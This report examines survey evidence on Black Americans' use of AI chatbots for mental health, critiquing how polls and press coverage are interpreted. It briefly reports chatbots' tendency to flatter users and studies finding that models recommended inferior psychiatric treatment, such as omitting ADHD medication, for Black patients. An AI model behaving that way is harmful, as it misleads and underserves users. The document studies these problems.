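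A more basic problem is that the published reasons cover health in general rather than mental health in particular. KFF asked everyone who had used AI for physical or mental health why they had done so, and only about half of them had used it for mental health. In the West Health and Gallup survey, just 24 percent of recent users had explored mental health or emotional concerns. Neither survey breaks down its published reasons by race. None of these polls reports how Black and White adults' reasons for using AI for mental health compare, which would bear most directly on the Word In Black finding.

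### Separating race from age and insurance

A rough calculation suggests that lack of insurance does not fully explain why Black adults used AI for mental health more than White adults did. About 10 percent of Black people under 65 have no insurance, according to census figures reported by Hill and colleagues. If the same is true of the Black adults in KFF's poll, and 30 percent of the uninsured ones used AI for mental health, as uninsured adults in general did, they would account for 3 of the 21 percentage points. The other 18 points would come from the 90 percent with insurance. That would mean 20 percent of insured Black adults used AI this way, compared with 14 percent of insured adults of all races and 12 percent of White adults with or without insurance.

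Whether people have insurance explains very little of the racial gap. The uninsured rate is about 3 points higher among Black people than among White people, and the difference in AI use between uninsured and insured adults is 16 points. Multiplying the two accounts for about half a point of the 9-point gap. The calculation covers only whether people have insurance, so other differences in access could still contribute to the gap.

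Age also complicates the comparison, because Black adults are younger on average than White adults, and young people use AI for mental health much more than older people do. If an extra 10 percent of Black adults were under 30 instead of 50 or older, KFF's rates for those age groups (28 and 8 percent) would raise the Black figure by 2 points, even with no difference between Black and White people of the same age. KFF notes that young adults are also more likely to be uninsured, so some of the difference between insured and uninsured adults may be due to age.

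Pew did some adjusted analysis, which compares people who are alike in these respects. Gottfried and colleagues write that the racial patterns they describe in their text persist after accounting for gender, age, income and education. But they discuss only some of the table's figures in the text. They write that White adults are the least likely to use chatbots in a few ways, such as getting news or diet and fitness information. They don't mention emotional support there, so it is unclear whether the adjustment covers the racial gap in that use.

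For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 and asked on how many days in a typical week they used generative AI or chatbots to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. The odds of doing so at least one day a week were 2.09 times as high for Black respondents as for White respondents (95 percent confidence interval 1.55 to 2.82), after adjusting for age, gender, income, education, employment, having a partner or a close friend to confide in, symptoms of depression or anxiety, and suicidal thoughts. KFF's unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.9, and Pew's give about 2.3. The surveys differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results do not suggest that adjusting for age and income shrinks the gap much. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of adolescents and young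 adults, also found higher adjusted odds for Black respondents.

Ueda and colleagues surveyed an opt-in sample from a commercial online panel, with quotas for age, sex, race and ethnicity. The invitation did not mention AI, which avoids one weakness of the Word In Black survey. But 35 percent of respondents used AI for mental health at least weekly, and 70 percent had seen a mental health professional at some point. They are clearly more engaged with both AI and therapy than the average American, so the racial difference among them may not match the one in the population.

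Their model also has no measure of insurance or access to care, so it can show that the gap is not mainly due to age or income, but not whether access explains it. Researchers would need two steps to test that. They would first adjust for factors such as age and symptom severity to estimate the racial gap between otherwise similar adults. They would then add measures of access, such as type of insurance, whether the person has a regular provider, and whether they had looked for a therapist in the past year and failed to find one they could afford or relate to. If access explains the gap, the odds ratio should fall toward 1 in the second step. If it stays near 2, something else is responsible. Adding all the variables at once would hide this change.

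KFF could start by comparing insured Black adults with insured White adults of similar ages in its existing data. It could not do the same for uninsured adults, because a sample with 200 Black adults would include only about 20 without insurance.

Even a survey that adjusted well for other differences would leave uncertain whether a lack of care leads people to use chatbots, because using a chatbot can also reduce the care people get. Among the 511 AI users in Ueda and colleagues' survey who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28 percent said they had gone less often since they started using AI for the same purpose. In the West Health and Gallup survey, 14 percent of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider because of what AI told them. Some chatbot users without a therapist may have had one when they started using the chatbot.

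## Surveys of teenagers and young adults

Among adults, the use of AI for mental health differs more by age than by race. Surveys of teenagers and young adults therefore reach the people most likely to turn to a chatbot for support. One of these surveys produced the most striking racial comparison in the press, which is that young Black people are five times more likely than young White people to ask a chatbot for mental health advice at least once a month. That comparison rests on the answers of 16 Black respondents, and "about twice as likely" would be a fairer summary.

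### How fast use is growing

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAND survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025. Participants came from a panel that RAND builds from random samples of home addresses, and 58 percent of those invited took part. After weighting, 19.2 percent had at some point asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally.

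*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), which reported RAND's previous survey, put the share at 13.1 percent. The rise from 13.1 to 19.2 percent is an increase of 47 percent. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes it as more than 40 percent, while *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) gives 60 percent. The higher figure probably comes from rounding. Hao Yu, one of the researchers, told Powell that use had gone from one in eight young people to almost one in five, and an increase from one-eighth to one-fifth is exactly 60 percent.

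Sampling chance alone would rarely produce a six-point rise in surveys of this size, but changes in the wording and the sample probably account for some of it. The first survey asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous. The second added "stressed," which probably applied to many students in November. The second sample was also older. People aged 12 to 14, who are the least likely to use chatbots for this, made up 30 percent of the first weighted sample and 20 percent of the second. Based on the number of users in each age group, that shift alone would add about one point.

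The growth took less than the year usually cited. The 2026 paper dates the first survey to 2024, but the researchers who ran that survey report collecting the answers in February and March 2025, eight or nine months before the second survey.

Most of the growth seems to have been among under-18s. The share of 18- to 21-year-olds who had asked a chatbot for advice rose only slightly, from 22.2 to 24.1 percent. Given the overall figures, the share among younger respondents must have roughly doubled, from about 8 to about 16 percent. However, the first survey included only 147 people aged 18 to 21, so its figure for them could easily be several points off.

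Regular use does not appear to have grown. The share of all young people who asked for advice at least monthly was 8.6 percent in the first survey and 8.2 percent in the second. Among users, the share fell from 65.5 percent to 42.8 percent. Most of the newer users "hardly ever" ask for advice, in the survey's wording. About 6 percent of users, or roughly one young person in 90, asked daily or almost daily.

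### Whether young Black people use chatbots more

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 a few weeks before RAND's second survey. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 percent of them had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The share was 21 percent among Black teens, 13 percent among Hispanic teens and 8 percent among White teens.

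To make this comparison possible, Pew invited extra Black and Hispanic families from a randomly recruited panel and paid Black panelists $40 to take part, compared with $10 for others. Its survey included 279 Black teens, about three times as many as RAND's. The margin of error on the 13-point gap between Black and White teens is about 7 points, so the true gap is probably between 6 and 20 points.

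Pew's teenagers differ from its adults in one respect. Among adults, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents all used chatbots for emotional support at similar rates, and White adults stood apart. Among teens it is Black respondents who stand apart, although the 8-point difference from Hispanic teens is barely larger than its margin of error. (Pew had too few Asian teens to report separately.)

RAND's first two surveys found no significant racial difference in the use of chatbots for mental health advice. In the second, 16 of 94 Black respondents (17 percent, unweighted) and 113 of 641 White respondents (18 percent) had asked a chatbot for such advice. The adjusted odds ratio for Black respondents relative to White respondents was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 1.55), so the data are consistent with anything from considerably less use among young Black people to somewhat more.

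Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two organizations' results. Pew's percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.1, with a rough interval of 1.8 to 5.2, which lies entirely above RAND's. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. RAND asked about advice on mental health, while Pew asked about "emotional support or advice," which would also cover a teenager who wanted company after a bad evening rather than advice. Black teens in Pew's survey were also more likely than White teens to have used chatbots for casual conversation (22 percent compared with 14 percent). The two surveys also covered different age ranges.

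Pew's result deserves more weight on this question because its Black sample is larger and its finding agrees with the national polls of adults. But it does not show that Black teens seek emotional support from chatbots because they lack access to care. They also reported higher use for most of the other purposes Pew asked about, including getting news and summarizing articles. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that 37 percent of Black teens were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with 23 percent of White teens. Someone who already relies on ChatGPT for homework may find it natural to mention a breakup there too. But general enthusiasm probably does not fully explain the difference, because Black teens were 2.6 times as likely as White teens to have sought emotional support from a chatbot and only about 1.2 times as likely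 to have searched for information with one.

### What an odds ratio of 5.45 means

RAND did find a racial difference in how often respondents asked chatbots for advice. Black respondents' odds of asking at least monthly were 5.45 times those of White respondents (confidence interval 1.44 to 20.66), after adjustment for sex, age, region, living in a metropolitan area and having recently talked to a physician about mental health.

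Word In Black's *Is AI Failing Black Americans in Healthcare?* wrongly applied this finding to all young people, reporting that young Black people were about five times more likely than their White peers to turn to a chatbot each month for advice on their mental health. McBain and colleagues asked about frequency only among people who had already sought such advice, so the comparison is between 16 Black users and 113 White users. The figure is also an odds ratio, which is not a ratio of likelihoods. The trade publication AJMC (2026) correctly limited the finding to users but still wrote "more than 5 times as likely." The journalists' wording is partly excusable because the researchers use nearly the same phrase in their own discussion.

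The paper doesn't report monthly use by race, so this example assumes that 35 percent of White users asked for advice at least monthly. Their odds of doing so are 0.35 divided by 0.65, or 0.54. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 5.45 gives odds of 2.93 for Black users, which convert to a share of 75 percent (2.93 divided by 3.93). Black users would then be about twice as likely as White users to ask at least monthly. They could not be five times as likely, because five times 35 percent is 175 percent.

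| Odds ratio | White users who ask monthly (assumed) | Black users who ask monthly (implied) | Black share divided by White share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 (low end of interval) | 35% | 44% | 1.2 |
| 5.45 (estimate) | 35% | 75% | 2.1 |
| 20.66 (high end of interval) | 35% | 92% | 2.6 |

The assumed White share of 35 percent is plausible. The share for users of all races was 42.8 percent, and the White share is probably lower because every other group had higher odds. Changing the assumption makes little difference, since a White share of 30 percent implies a Black share of 70 percent, and a White share of 40 percent implies 78 percent.

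Word In Black's claim was about all young people, including those who never ask a chatbot about their mental health. In RAND's survey, about 17 or 18 percent of each group had ever asked. The same example therefore suggests that about 13 percent of all young Black people ask monthly, still about twice the share of all young White people (6 percent).

Even this may overstate the difference. Seventy-five percent of 16 people is 12, while 35 percent would be 5 or 6. The finding thus depends on about half a dozen teenagers and young adults, and it would change if they had remembered their habits a little differently. The researchers also made 11 comparisons between White respondents and other racial groups, across four outcomes. If there were no real differences, the chance of at least one result this strong would be roughly one in ten. McBain and colleagues point out the small sample and call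 for further research.

### Whether they find the advice helpful

In RAND's second survey, 25 percent of users rated the advice "very helpful," 67 percent "somewhat helpful," and 8 percent "not helpful." The 92 percent who called it helpful may include people who thought it was just all right, because two of the three possible answers were favorable. RAND's researchers add that the ratings may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter their users.

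In the first survey, a similar share of users, 92.7 percent, found the advice helpful, but Black users had much lower odds of saying so than White users (adjusted odds ratio 0.15, interval 0.04 to 0.65). The gap is less extreme than the ratio may suggest. If 95 percent of White users found the advice helpful, the ratio implies that 74 percent of Black users did, and the ends of the interval imply 43 and 93 percent. The researchers took the result as a sign that chatbots may lack cultural competency, which Word In Black also asked about in its survey. That explanation fits the difference, but the researchers did not ask respondents what was unhelpful.

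The difference did not reappear in the second survey, which found no significant differences in helpfulness between any groups, though the researchers could not calculate an odds ratio for Black users because all 16 gave the same answer. That answer was almost certainly that the advice helped, since so few users of any race said otherwise.

Agreement among sixteen people is weak evidence, but it counts against the earlier finding. If only 74 percent of young Black users found chatbots helpful, the chance that 16 chosen at random would all say so would be less than 1 percent. If the true figure were 92 percent, the same as for everyone else, the chance would be about one in four. Chatbots may have improved between the surveys, but it seems more likely that the first survey, which had 103 Black respondents and perhaps 13 Black users, exaggerated a small difference or showed one that did not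 exist.

The two racial findings come from different surveys, and neither survey found both. Together, they don't establish that young Black people keep going back to a tool that serves them badly because they have nothing better.

### Who knows about it

Sixty-three percent of the users in RAND's second survey had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for mental health advice. (Word In Black rounded this up to "more than 2 of 3.") Twenty-eight percent had told a friend, and 16 percent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. The researchers worry that so few told an adult, because a parent or doctor cannot correct the advice without knowing about it.

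The figure is hard to judge without a comparison, and McBain and colleagues know of no survey of how many young people keep ordinary therapy from their parents. In a federal survey, however, teenagers and parents largely agreed about what medical care the teenager had received. Many users may also have had little to disclose. More than half hardly ever asked for advice, and someone who once typed a question about exam nerves might not think to mention it, just as they might not mention a Google search. The share of daily users who had told someone would be more useful, but the published results do not include it.

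RAND's survey cannot establish whether young Black users are more secretive than White users about asking chatbots for mental health advice. Their odds of having told someone were 0.57 times those of White users, but the interval, 0.18 to 1.81, includes both lower and higher odds. Word In Black's article reports that Black boys are less likely than Black girls to disclose their use and are often in acute distress by the time they turn to a chatbot. It attributes this to researchers without naming a study. This could be true, but RAND's 16 Black users are far too few to divide by sex. Across all races, the evidence on sex differences in use is mixed. RAND found that girls and young women had about twice the odds of boys and young men of asking for mental health advice, while Pew found that teenage boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same kinds of tasks.

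Pew also surveyed one parent of each teenager. Sixty-four percent of teens said they used chatbots, but only 51 percent of parents said their teen did, and another 28 percent were not sure. Emotional support was the only use that a majority of parents opposed, with 58 percent saying they would not be OK with it and 18 percent saying they would. Teens who expect their parents to disapprove have a reason not to tell them about it.

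In Pew's survey, 27 percent of Black parents said they would be comfortable with their teen getting emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 17 percent of White parents and 18 percent of Hispanic parents. Acceptance was also higher in households with incomes below $30,000 (30 percent) than in those earning $75,000 or more (18 percent). This does not simply reflect more enthusiasm for the technology, since lower-income parents were less comfortable than higher-income parents with chatbots for several everyday purposes, such as searching for information. Parents who know how hard it is to find or pay for a therapist may be more willing to accept a substitute, but Pew did not ask for their reasons, and these figures do not separate income from race.

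### Symptoms and professional care

Young people who consult AI about their health tend to be in worse mental health than those who don't. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults led by university researcher Yusen Zhai. Those who asked AI health questions had 52 percent greater odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46 percent greater odds for depression. If 40 percent of the other young adults screened positive for anxiety, about 50 percent of those who asked AI would. The study concerns health questions in general, and it does not show that AI causes the symptoms, since anxious people have more health questions to ask.

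In RAND's second survey, young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were also more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice. Of this group, 27.7 percent had done so, and the overall results imply a figure of about 17 percent for the other respondents. Greater need probably leads people to both doctors and chatbots.

About seven in ten of the users in RAND's survey had not talked to a physician about their mental health in that time, though not all of them will have needed to. Yu told Powell that the country has an acute shortage of psychiatrists, especially for children. McBain and colleagues suggest that Black users may return to chatbots more often because professional care is harder for them to get or less responsive to their needs. They did not ask about insurance, cost or failed attempts to find a therapist, so they could not test either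 explanation.

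## What Black adults say they want and fear from AI in interviews and focused surveys

Opinion polls show that many Black adults use chatbots and many distrust them, but not how use and distrust are related. The users and the doubters may partly be different people, since KFF found far more trust in AI among those who had used it for mental health than among those who had not.

Some people use AI even though they expect it to treat them unfairly, and this can be reasonable because the decision also depends on what else is available. Someone who expects bias from both a chatbot and a therapist may still choose the chatbot because it is free, family and friends need never know about it, and it shows no sign of disapproval. In that case, the fears that Word In Black's respondents reported would do little to stop them from using a chatbot.

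Interviews and small surveys of Black adults give some support for parts of this explanation, though many of the people interviewed would rather have a human who understands them than a machine.

### Bias from doctors and bias from machines

The most detailed evidence comes from *Promise or Peril?* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026), which describes a survey and workshops with Black adults in one metropolitan area in the Southeast in June and July 2024. All three researchers work for Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot, and they recruited from people who had signed up to take part in Google's research. They chose 18 of the 147 people who responded. Participants had to be interested in racial equity in health, and all but one had already used AI, so the group was probably more open to AI than Black adults in general and more alert to racism in medicine.

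Sixteen of the 18 attended the workshops. In the first, the researchers explained how AI can become biased and showed short videos of a mental health chatbot and of software that detects pain from a patient's face. In the second, participants discussed their own group's survey answers, using stickers to mark results that encouraged, concerned, surprised or confused them.

In the survey, 15 of the 18 participants called racial bias in medicine a major problem, and 14 thought using more AI would probably or definitely reduce it. Some explained why in the workshops. One man who works in health care said Black people are more willing to trust "a faceless, nameless, you know, system" than White providers, given the history. After the researchers had explained how AI can discriminate, another man said he thought he had better chances with AI than with a White doctor, because AI is not a person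 and would not "naturally discriminate against me."

Other participants expected AI to reproduce human bias. One man said the people who program the computers share the "biased thought process" of doctors who dismiss Black patients' pain. A woman said Black people already face bias in person and "don't need the machine to feel the same way about us."

One participant warned, like others, that AI could absorb its makers' racial biases, yet he also wanted to use it to check on doctors and get a fairer chance at a correct diagnosis. He accepted that AI was risky, but said that "you wanna take better risk than others."

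Several participants worried less about the technology than about the people who would use it. One woman said that even if software correctly detected a Black patient's pain, she would "still have to rely on the medical staff to do their part." She would feel better if the AI also checked afterward that the patient had received treatment. Her concern applies mainly to AI in hospitals and clinics. A person who talks to ChatGPT at home does not need a provider to act fairly on what it says, which may be part of its appeal. But another woman doubted that people her age would trust even an app on their own phones. She thought they would suspect that a therapist was reading their messages, or that they could be "locked up."

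Parker and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and Rich, who found that Black participants who mistrusted doctors and nurses considered health AI just as untrustworthy and unfair. This is evidence against the idea that distrust of doctors makes people trust machines. But people who expect equally unfair treatment from both may still prefer a chatbot because of cost or privacy.

A survey of Black women also found enthusiasm for AI alongside suspicion of the organizations behind it. *Beyond the blank slate*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025), reports that 94 percent of respondents were impressed by what AI can do and 53 percent were anxious about its future use, so at least 47 percent were both. Eighty-one percent thought AI had many beneficial applications, but only 6 percent believed organizations use it ethically. Forty-five percent thought the people who create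 AI do not care about their community's well-being.

These figures come from 58 women. The researchers, from Marlborough School and a robotics lab at Hunter College in New York, recruited them through community and personal networks in February and March 2025 and entered them in a raffle for a $20 gift card. They call the study preliminary and had not yet published it. If friends and acquaintances of the researchers took part, their opinions may be more alike than those of Black women nationally. The survey also included questions about trauma passed down through generations, which could have reminded participants of past mistreatment. The study had no comparison group.

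The survey asked about AI in general, including its use by the police and the military, so a woman could distrust the organizations that use AI without expecting ChatGPT to give her worse advice about grief. But 67 percent preferred dealing with a human even for routine tasks, so it seems unlikely that most of these women would choose a chatbot over an equally available person for something as personal as depression.

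### Privacy, cost and judgment

Many people, however, cannot easily find a human who will listen without judging them. In *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults*, Popowski, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) studied 25 Black adults who had experienced depression or anxiety but were not seeing a therapist or taking medication for it. Twenty were women. The researchers, from Northwestern University, the nonprofit Mental Health America and other institutions, recruited 22 participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and three through Mental Health America's free online screening questionnaires.

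Over 24 days in June and July 2023, the participants answered questions under pseudonyms in an online discussion group open only to them and the researchers. For 18 of those days, they also received text messages from an automated program called Small Steps SMS. Six women then gave interviews of 20 to 25 minutes.

Small Steps asked questions and responded to the answers, but unlike today's chatbots, it used messages written in advance. Their content came from 11 established psychotherapy strategies and stories collected from people with mental health problems. One participant still called it "the AI." The difference matters when comparing it with ChatGPT, because staff can check prewritten messages for bias before anyone receives them, but not replies that a language model produces during a conversation.

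Twenty-three of the 25 participants considered text messages a convenient way to learn coping techniques. One said the program was "like having your own personal counselor no judgment at all," and another said programs like it save time and money.

Twenty-two participants said that discrimination and racism harm Black people's mental health, and 18 were wary of talking about their experiences. They feared that non-Black people, including therapists, would disbelieve or dismiss their accounts of racism, and that other Black people would stigmatize mental illness. One woman had heard from distant relatives that therapy "is not for our people." Participants who expected both reactions had few people to confide in, which helps explain why not being judged mattered so much.

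This supports the idea that people may turn to a machine to avoid being judged, but most of the improvements participants suggested involved more human contact. Fifteen wanted the program to directly address problems Black people face, such as racism, and several wanted Black people to write the content. Nine wanted to talk directly with other Black users. Eight wanted help finding Black clinicians. Participants praised the discussion group as a safe place to disclose distress because it was anonymous, staff moderated it, and everyone in it was Black and had been through something similar. A few wanted future groups to be closed to everyone else, though a multiracial participant who had felt excluded from Black spaces before asked that people like her be welcome.

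Ten participants particularly liked the stories from real people, and one said they made her "feel less alone." A general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT offers privacy and can write a convincing story about a Black woman recovering from depression, but it cannot reassure readers that somebody lived it. Giving a chatbot a Black persona may not help much. Parker and colleagues cite an earlier study by Harrington and Egede, which found that older Black adults could relate better to Black chatbot characters, but changing a character's race did little to overcome their distrust of the health system.

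The counts in the Northwestern study are a rough guide to opinion even within this small group. Participants could read one another's answers, and the researchers paid them extra for replying, so some may have raised a subject only because someone else had. No one raised concerns about privacy, but the researchers did not ask about it specifically, so this is weak evidence that no one had any. In an earlier study of text messaging between Black women and mental health professionals, participants raised concerns about privacy and confidentiality.

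People can also mean different things by privacy. For *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) held a two-day workshop on the West Coast with 13 people aged 18 to 24, two of them Black. When privacy came up, participants mostly talked about gossip, such as a friend repeating what they had said. Few discussed what the company behind a chatbot might do with their messages. To someone who mainly fears that relatives will find out, a chatbot can seem more private than a friend, even though a company receives all their messages.

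One of the two Black participants, a 20-year-old woman, used chatbots for mental health at least once a week. She was willing to share "as much as possible" so that the chatbot would understand her as a young Black adult, and she worried about privacy only for details that could identify her, such as a home address or a password. The other, a 20-year-old man, never used chatbots for this purpose, but during the workshop he asked ChatGPT about social anxiety that stemmed from being a minority at school. The reply contained general encouragement but no questions about his situation. He criticized such advice as "one-size-fits-all," a complaint about cultural fit rather than racial bias.

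AI appealed less to the Google participants for mental health than for most other medical purposes. This suggests that privacy and freedom from judgment were not decisive, since they should make AI more appealing for mental health. Fifteen of the 18 would want AI to help screen them for skin cancer, but only seven would want to use a mental health chatbot, and eight would not. One woman who was happy to use chatbots for help with writing said "Absolutely not!" to using them for emotional support.

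The participants' objections were mainly about competence. The man who had spoken of trusting a faceless system thought a chatbot would miss cues in a person's tone of voice. Others feared that it would fail to recognize serious distress, or that people would rely on it because it tells them what they want to hear. A man who was in therapy and on medication said that when he is in serious need, even the people around him don't really help, so something on his phone would not be enough.

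Some of the same people still saw uses for chatbots. The man concerned about tone of voice thought they could provide a "soft introduction" to getting help for people held back by stigma. Another suggested using one between therapy sessions, when the therapist is unavailable. A woman in the group saw a lack of health insurance as a barrier to using AI for mental health, because she thought people should use it alongside therapy. By her reasoning, losing access to a therapist would be a reason to use a chatbot less, whereas the access explanation predicts more use.

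### Racism as a reason to seek support online

Discrimination could also increase the use of digital support more directly, by causing distress that people want help with. *Online Racism, Digital Mental Health Tools, and Online Mental Health Communication* (Holland, Walker and colleagues, January 2026) examined this in a survey of 1,005 Black adults aged 18 to 29. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, with quotas for gender, education and region, and answered between July and September 2024.

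Almost 89 percent of respondents had encountered at least some online racism in the past six months, such as racist comments or videos that portray Black people negatively. Respondents rated how often they had encountered each of six kinds, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). About half of all respondents had tried to get help from digital tools for their mental health or emotions in the past year.

People who encountered more online racism were more likely to have used these tools. The odds ratio was 1.72 (95 percent confidence interval 1.42 to 2.08) in a model that adjusted for depression, and 1.84 (1.53 to 2.21) in one that adjusted for anxiety. Both models also adjusted for age, gender and internet use. An odds ratio for a scale like this normally describes a one-point increase, which would mean that if half of the people at one point on the scale had used digital tools, about 63 to 65 percent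 of those one point higher would have.

Respondents whose answers indicated depression were also more likely to use the tools (odds ratio 2.02), as were those with signs of anxiety (1.71). But the link between online racism and use of the tools did not differ significantly between people with and without signs of either condition. Online racism therefore seems to be associated with seeking support even among people who fall below the usual threshold for depression or anxiety and might not think of seeing a therapist.

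People who encountered more racism took part more often in online discussions of mental health, for example by joining groups or describing their own struggles. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to racism was associated with an increase of about a third of a standard deviation in this activity.

Online racism is associated with Black young adults seeking mental health support, but the study that found this link can't show that racism leads them to seek help. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they cannot tell which came first. Someone might download a wellness app after a week of racist comments, but someone who joins an online support group might also encounter racism there. The paper's claims are more cautious than those in NC State's press release, *Study Finds Online Racism Associated With Black Young Adults Seeking Mental Health*, in which co-author Vanessa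 Volpe says the work sheds light on how far young adults are "taking action to protect their mental health in light of that racism."

The order is even harder to establish because the questions cover different periods. Respondents reported racism over six months but tool use over a year, so some may have used an app before they saw any of the racist posts they reported. Spending more time on social media could also increase both reported racism and tool use, because it probably exposes people to more racist posts and more advertisements for mental health apps. The researchers adjusted for internet use, but 61 percent of respondents chose the highest option, "almost constantly," and the adjustment cannot distinguish heavy from very heavy users within that group. Holland and colleagues suggest daily diaries, which could show whether people use the tools more after days when they encounter racism.

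Even if racism leads people to seek digital support, they may not be seeking a chatbot. The survey listed wellness apps, apps for treating conditions such as depression, online or telephone therapy, and online support groups, but not AI chatbots, though respondents could write in other tools. Therapy and support groups involve talking to a professional or to other people, so some respondents may have wanted the human contact that a chatbot lacks. Still, the finding suggests that online racism does not put young Black adults off digital support altogether. They may see a meditation app as separate from the social media sites where they encounter abuse.

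### Using a chatbot without trusting it

The argument that people can use a chatbot without trusting it also depends on whether its practical benefits can outweigh a lack of trust. In November 2025, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who use chatbots for emotional support. Their paper, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), tested how trust and perceived benefits relate to use. In its statistical model, people's opinions of a chatbot could affect how often they used it both through trust and through benefits such as its availability at any hour.

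Across all users, trust and perceived benefits were both linked to frequency of use. But among the 377 users without a college degree, perceived benefits were strongly linked to frequency of use, while trust had no clear link. The same was true of users aged 45 and older. People who ranked themselves low in social standing showed a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Those with the fewest alternatives may therefore be the most willing to use a chatbot they do not particularly trust.

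Expecting bias still seems to discourage people from using chatbots. Users who perceived more bias in them tended to see fewer benefits, trust them less and use them less often. The effect on use was modest, with use about 0.18 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of perceived bias. This may be an underestimate, because the analysis left out people who did not use chatbots for emotional support, including anyone deterred by fear of bias.

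These results apply to Black Americans only by analogy. Only 184 of the users lived in the United States, and the researchers did not analyze race. When they asked about bias, they asked about assumptions involving things such as culture, religion, gender and sexual orientation. Frequent use may also have led people to see more benefits, rather than the other way around.

Closer evidence comes from outside mental health. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed 13 Black Americans who use AI writing tools. They found a strong tradeoff between the tools' help with writing and the feeling that "it wasn't built for us." The participants used the tools anyway. But people may be less willing to make the same compromise with their mental health, because a bad answer about a panic attack could do more harm than an unwelcome wording suggestion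 in an email, which the user can ignore.

The interviews make it plausible that a Black adult could expect bias from a chatbot and use it anyway, but they do not show how common this is. A survey could measure this by asking Black adults how fairly they expect a therapist and a chatbot to treat them, and which they would choose if both were free and available that day. If many current chatbot users chose the therapist, cost and waiting times would more likely explain their use. If they still chose the chatbot while expecting it to be no fairer, privacy and freedom from judgment would be more likely explanations. Asking the same people about a Black therapist would show how many of them simply want someone who understands them.

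## Tests of whether AI recommends different psychiatric care for Black patients

Many Black adults fear that AI is racially biased. Researchers usually check for this with a vignette test, giving a model the same written case several times and changing only one detail, such as the patient's race. In psychiatry, several of these tests have found that race changes the answers, sometimes greatly. Tests in other areas of medicine, including some of the most careful ones, have mostly found small racial differences or none.

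### How a vignette test works

Researchers write several versions of a case, such as a few paragraphs about a 30-year-old who cannot concentrate at work. One version might state that the patient is Black, another might only imply it with a name more common among Black Americans, and a third might leave race out. Some tests also include a version that describes the patient as White. Everything else stays the same, so if the AI's answers differ on average, the racial cue must be the reason.

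Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers therefore need to average many answers to each version of the case and measure how often those answers differ. Suppose a model recommends medication in 80 percent of its answers, whatever the patient's race. Two answers will then differ on medication 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2, since either answer could be the one that omits it). Someone who compared one answer about a Black patient with one about a White patient could easily mistake this randomness for bias.

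*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which researchers repeated identical prompts to an AI system making clinical decisions. The system changed its decision in 8.7 percent of pairs. The rate was 2.2 percent for decisions about intensive care and 17.9 percent for decisions about caution with controlled substances.

The last step is scoring the answers. If the model has to name one diagnosis or answer yes or no, a computer can count the results. Treatment plans written in prose usually need human raters, who may find the bias they expect if they know which version of the case produced each answer. Researchers can hide the version from raters, but an answer that repeats the patient's name or race will reveal it.

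### The study in *npj Digital Medicine*

The tags on Gore's December article include the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They probably refer to *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, which the journal published in June 2025. That study tested the same three products and NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3 model.

The researchers, led by a team at the Cedars-Sinai medical center in Los Angeles, gave each model 10 cases covering five diagnoses, including schizophrenia, depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each case had three versions, according to TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*. The first did not mention race, the second gave the patient a name associated with the Black population, and the third used the same name and stated that the patient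 was Black. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the answers and scored them for bias from 0 to 3, with 3 the most biased.

The diagnoses changed little, and most of the bias scores for them were 1.5 or lower, according to the Maryland Psychiatric foundation page *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*. But the raters found that the models often proposed inferior treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was Black. For schizophrenia and anxiety, most models had treatment scores of 2.0 or higher. NewMes-15 was the most biased and Gemini the least, which is mildly reassuring because ordinary users are much more likely to have Gemini on their phones.

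In one of the ADHD cases, ChatGPT and NewMes-15 both recommended medication when the case did not mention race, but left it out without explanation when the case stated that the patient was Black. Medication is a standard treatment for ADHD and works for many patients, so omitting it would leave a Black patient without an effective option. A clinician might have good reasons to avoid medication, such as a heart condition or a history of drug misuse, but the two versions of the case described the same medical history.

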